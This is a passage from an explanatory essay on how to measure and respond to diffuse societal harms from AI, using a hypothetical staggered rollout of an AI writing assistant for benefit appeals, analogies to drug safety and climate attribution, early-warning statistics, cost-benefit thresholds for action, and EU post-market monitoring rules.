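Suppose a national agency hears appeals from people it has refused benefits. Claimants already write 40% of the appeals with AI, and the agency plans to add an AI writing assistant to its online form. It randomly chooses 20 of its 40 regional offices to get the assistant now, and the other 20 get it a year later. Claimants report anonymously whether they used AI, because software that detects AI writing is unreliable. A panel of experienced officials interviews a random sample of claimants and decides their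 cases again.

| | First 20 offices | Other 20 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals written with AI | 40% → 80% | 40% → 50% |
| Average wait | 30 → 44 days | 30 → 38 days |
| Decisions the panel would change | 10% → 13% | 10% → 11% |

Waits rose by 14 days in the first offices, but they also rose by 8 days in the other offices, perhaps because of a recession. The assistant's own effect is therefore 6 days, not the 14 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

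The agency can also estimate the effect of AI writing in general. The assistant raised the share of appeals written by AI by 40 percentage points in the first offices, compared with 10 in the others. If the extra 30 points caused the 6 extra days, raising the share from zero to 80% would add about 16 days. This assumes that every additional AI-written appeal causes the same delay, which is unlikely when an office is near capacity.

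If the panel reviewed 50 decisions per office each year, the 2-point difference in errors could easily be due to chance. It would need to review nearly 400 per office, and more if the offices' error rates changed differently for unrelated reasons.

The trial would still not explain how the errors happened. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that officials may misjudge fluent writing even when every writer is genuine. To test this, the agency could give some officials appeals in the claimants' own words and give others AI-polished versions with the same facts. If the polished versions succeeded more often, officials would be rewarding style.

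### Lessons from drug safety and climate science

Drug regulators also look for rare harm among millions of people. They collect reports of suspected side effects and check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. If liver failure makes up 5% of reports about a new drug but only 1% of reports about other drugs, regulators have a reason to investigate. Researchers then compare the medical records of patients who took the drug with those of similar patients who didn't.

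An AI regulator could copy the first step, for example by checking whether one assistant draws an unusual share of complaints about false voting information. The second step is harder to copy because companies change their assistants every few weeks and outsiders can't see who uses them, whereas a drug remains the same chemical and prescription records show who took it and when. A drug also harms the person who takes it, but someone who waits two years for a court hearing because of AI-written claims may never have used AI.

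Climate scientists have no unexposed group at all, because there is no second Earth without greenhouse gas emissions. They simulate one, and compare how often an extreme event happens in models with and without emissions. If its yearly probability is *p*₀ without emissions and *p*₁ with them, the share of the present risk that emissions explain is

1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

If a heatwave would occur once in 50 years without emissions but now occurs once in 10, the share of its current probability attributable to emissions is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%.

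The same formula would work for a court backlog or a disputed election if anyone could estimate *p*₀. Climate scientists can do so because their models rest on well-tested physics and more than a century of measurements. No equation predicts how voters respond to a chatbot, and a model that fits past data may fail because AI has changed how people behave. People may also change their behaviour when they hear the result, a problem that doesn't arise in modelling the atmosphere. For now, an estimate that AI explains 30% of a fall in trust would depend mostly on the modeller's assumptions.

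### Warning signs of a threshold

A society near the threshold of collapse may recover more slowly from small setbacks. In the toy model of damage and repair, a society settled at a capacity of 0.9 recovers half of a small loss in about 9 periods, while one settled at 0.6, closer to the threshold, takes about 35.

When setbacks last longer, each reading also resembles the one before it more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. If a fraction *φ* of every setback remains one period later, the autocorrelation is *φ*, and random shocks with variance *σ*² make the measure itself vary by

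*σ*²/(1 − *φ*²)

Between 0.9 and 0.6 in the toy model, *φ* rises from 0.92 to 0.98 and the variance almost quadruples.

These signs have a mixed record. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Michigan and saw warnings more than a year before its food web had fully changed. But Sarah Burthe and colleagues looked for the signs in long-term wildlife records and found that false alarms and misses were both common. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found no rise in autocorrelation before major stock market crashes, although prices swung more widely.

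A change in how data are reported can cause a false alarm. If a pollster started publishing the average of the last three surveys, autocorrelation would rise without any change in public opinion. Misses happen when a large shock arrives suddenly, or when a system with no threshold declines.

Social data is also too sparse. Gallup has nearly 50 yearly readings since 1979. With so few, the typical chance error in an autocorrelation of 0.92 is about 0.06, as large as the whole rise in the toy model. Measuring recovery directly would be more practical, for example by recording how long courts take to clear the extra cases after each strike or computer failure.

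### How much evidence should trigger action?

The usual 5% limit on false alarms is a convention for research and says nothing about whether to act, which also depends on what is at stake. In the simplest case, a measure is worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real exceeds

cost of the measure / harm it would prevent

Suppose officials suspect that AI assistants are discouraging people from voting by post, and value the harm they could prevent at $250 million. A $5 million information campaign would be worthwhile if the chance that they are right is above 2%. A restriction on assistants that costs users $200 million would be worthwhile only if that chance is above 80%. The same evidence can justify the campaign but not the restriction. Officials would have to guess the probability and put a price on lost votes, and people who disagree about AI will guess differently.

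People who want stronger proof before acting can point to past false alarms. Fears about filter bubbles turned out to be exaggerated, and the British and Californian trials found that chatbots left people at least as well informed as the alternatives. Restrictions would take away those benefits. A rule against misleading answers could also let a government suppress true ones, and it might stay in force long after the alarm had proved false. Officials who warn of a danger that never appears may be ignored next time.

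Those who would act sooner reply that waiting has risks that are easy to overlook. A slow harm may take ten years to prove, and by then few people or offices without AI may be left for comparison. The damage may also weaken the courts, journalists and agencies that would have to respond to it. Some losses, such as the skills of staff whom an agency has replaced, are hard to reverse. Diffuse harm also produces little evidence even when it is real, so a high standard of proof favours doing nothing.

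Society can adapt to AI as well as restrict it. Adaptation, as the term is used in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), reduces the harm from AI systems that people already have. Society can make harmful use more difficult, limit the damage when it happens, or repair the damage afterwards. For election manipulation, the paper's examples are criminal penalties, public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote. A government can adapt in advance or wait until it sees harm.

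Some adaptation would be useful even if the fears about AI are wrong. A court with spare judges can handle a surge of cases whether it comes from a recession or from AI-written claims. But spare judges cost money every year, and a government that prepares for every plausible harm will have less money for problems it already knows about. The two sides also disagree about whether an unnecessary restriction or the damage from acting too late would be harder to undo.

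### Who has the data and who must act

AI companies hold the conversations, courts and agencies hold the records of delays and appeals, and pollsters and national statistics offices hold data on what people say they believe. Linking these records could reveal far more than any of them alone, but it would create a file of people's private questions and political opinions. Asking volunteers to share their data is safer. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 326 participants agreed to share data on how much they used ChatGPT, though people who agree may not be typical.

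The EU has gone furthest in requiring post-market monitoring, which means that companies must keep watching their products after release. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, Article 72 of the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets benefits. Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice requires it for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the act. The EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

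Both texts require companies to collect and analyse relevant data, but neither specifies a method. Two companies could therefore have the same problem, measure it differently and reach opposite conclusions. Mengesha and colleagues argue that measuring harms too diffuse or private for incident reports requires both company data and surveys of how common the harms are.

A company can correct a fault in its AI assistant, but it can't hire judges or rerun an election. Those decisions belong to governments, which are usually free to ignore a worrying trend. A legislature could limit that freedom with a rule set in advance, such as one requiring a public inquiry whenever the average wait for an appeal stays above six months for two years. However, an agency could avoid the inquiry by rejecting appeals faster without reading them properly.
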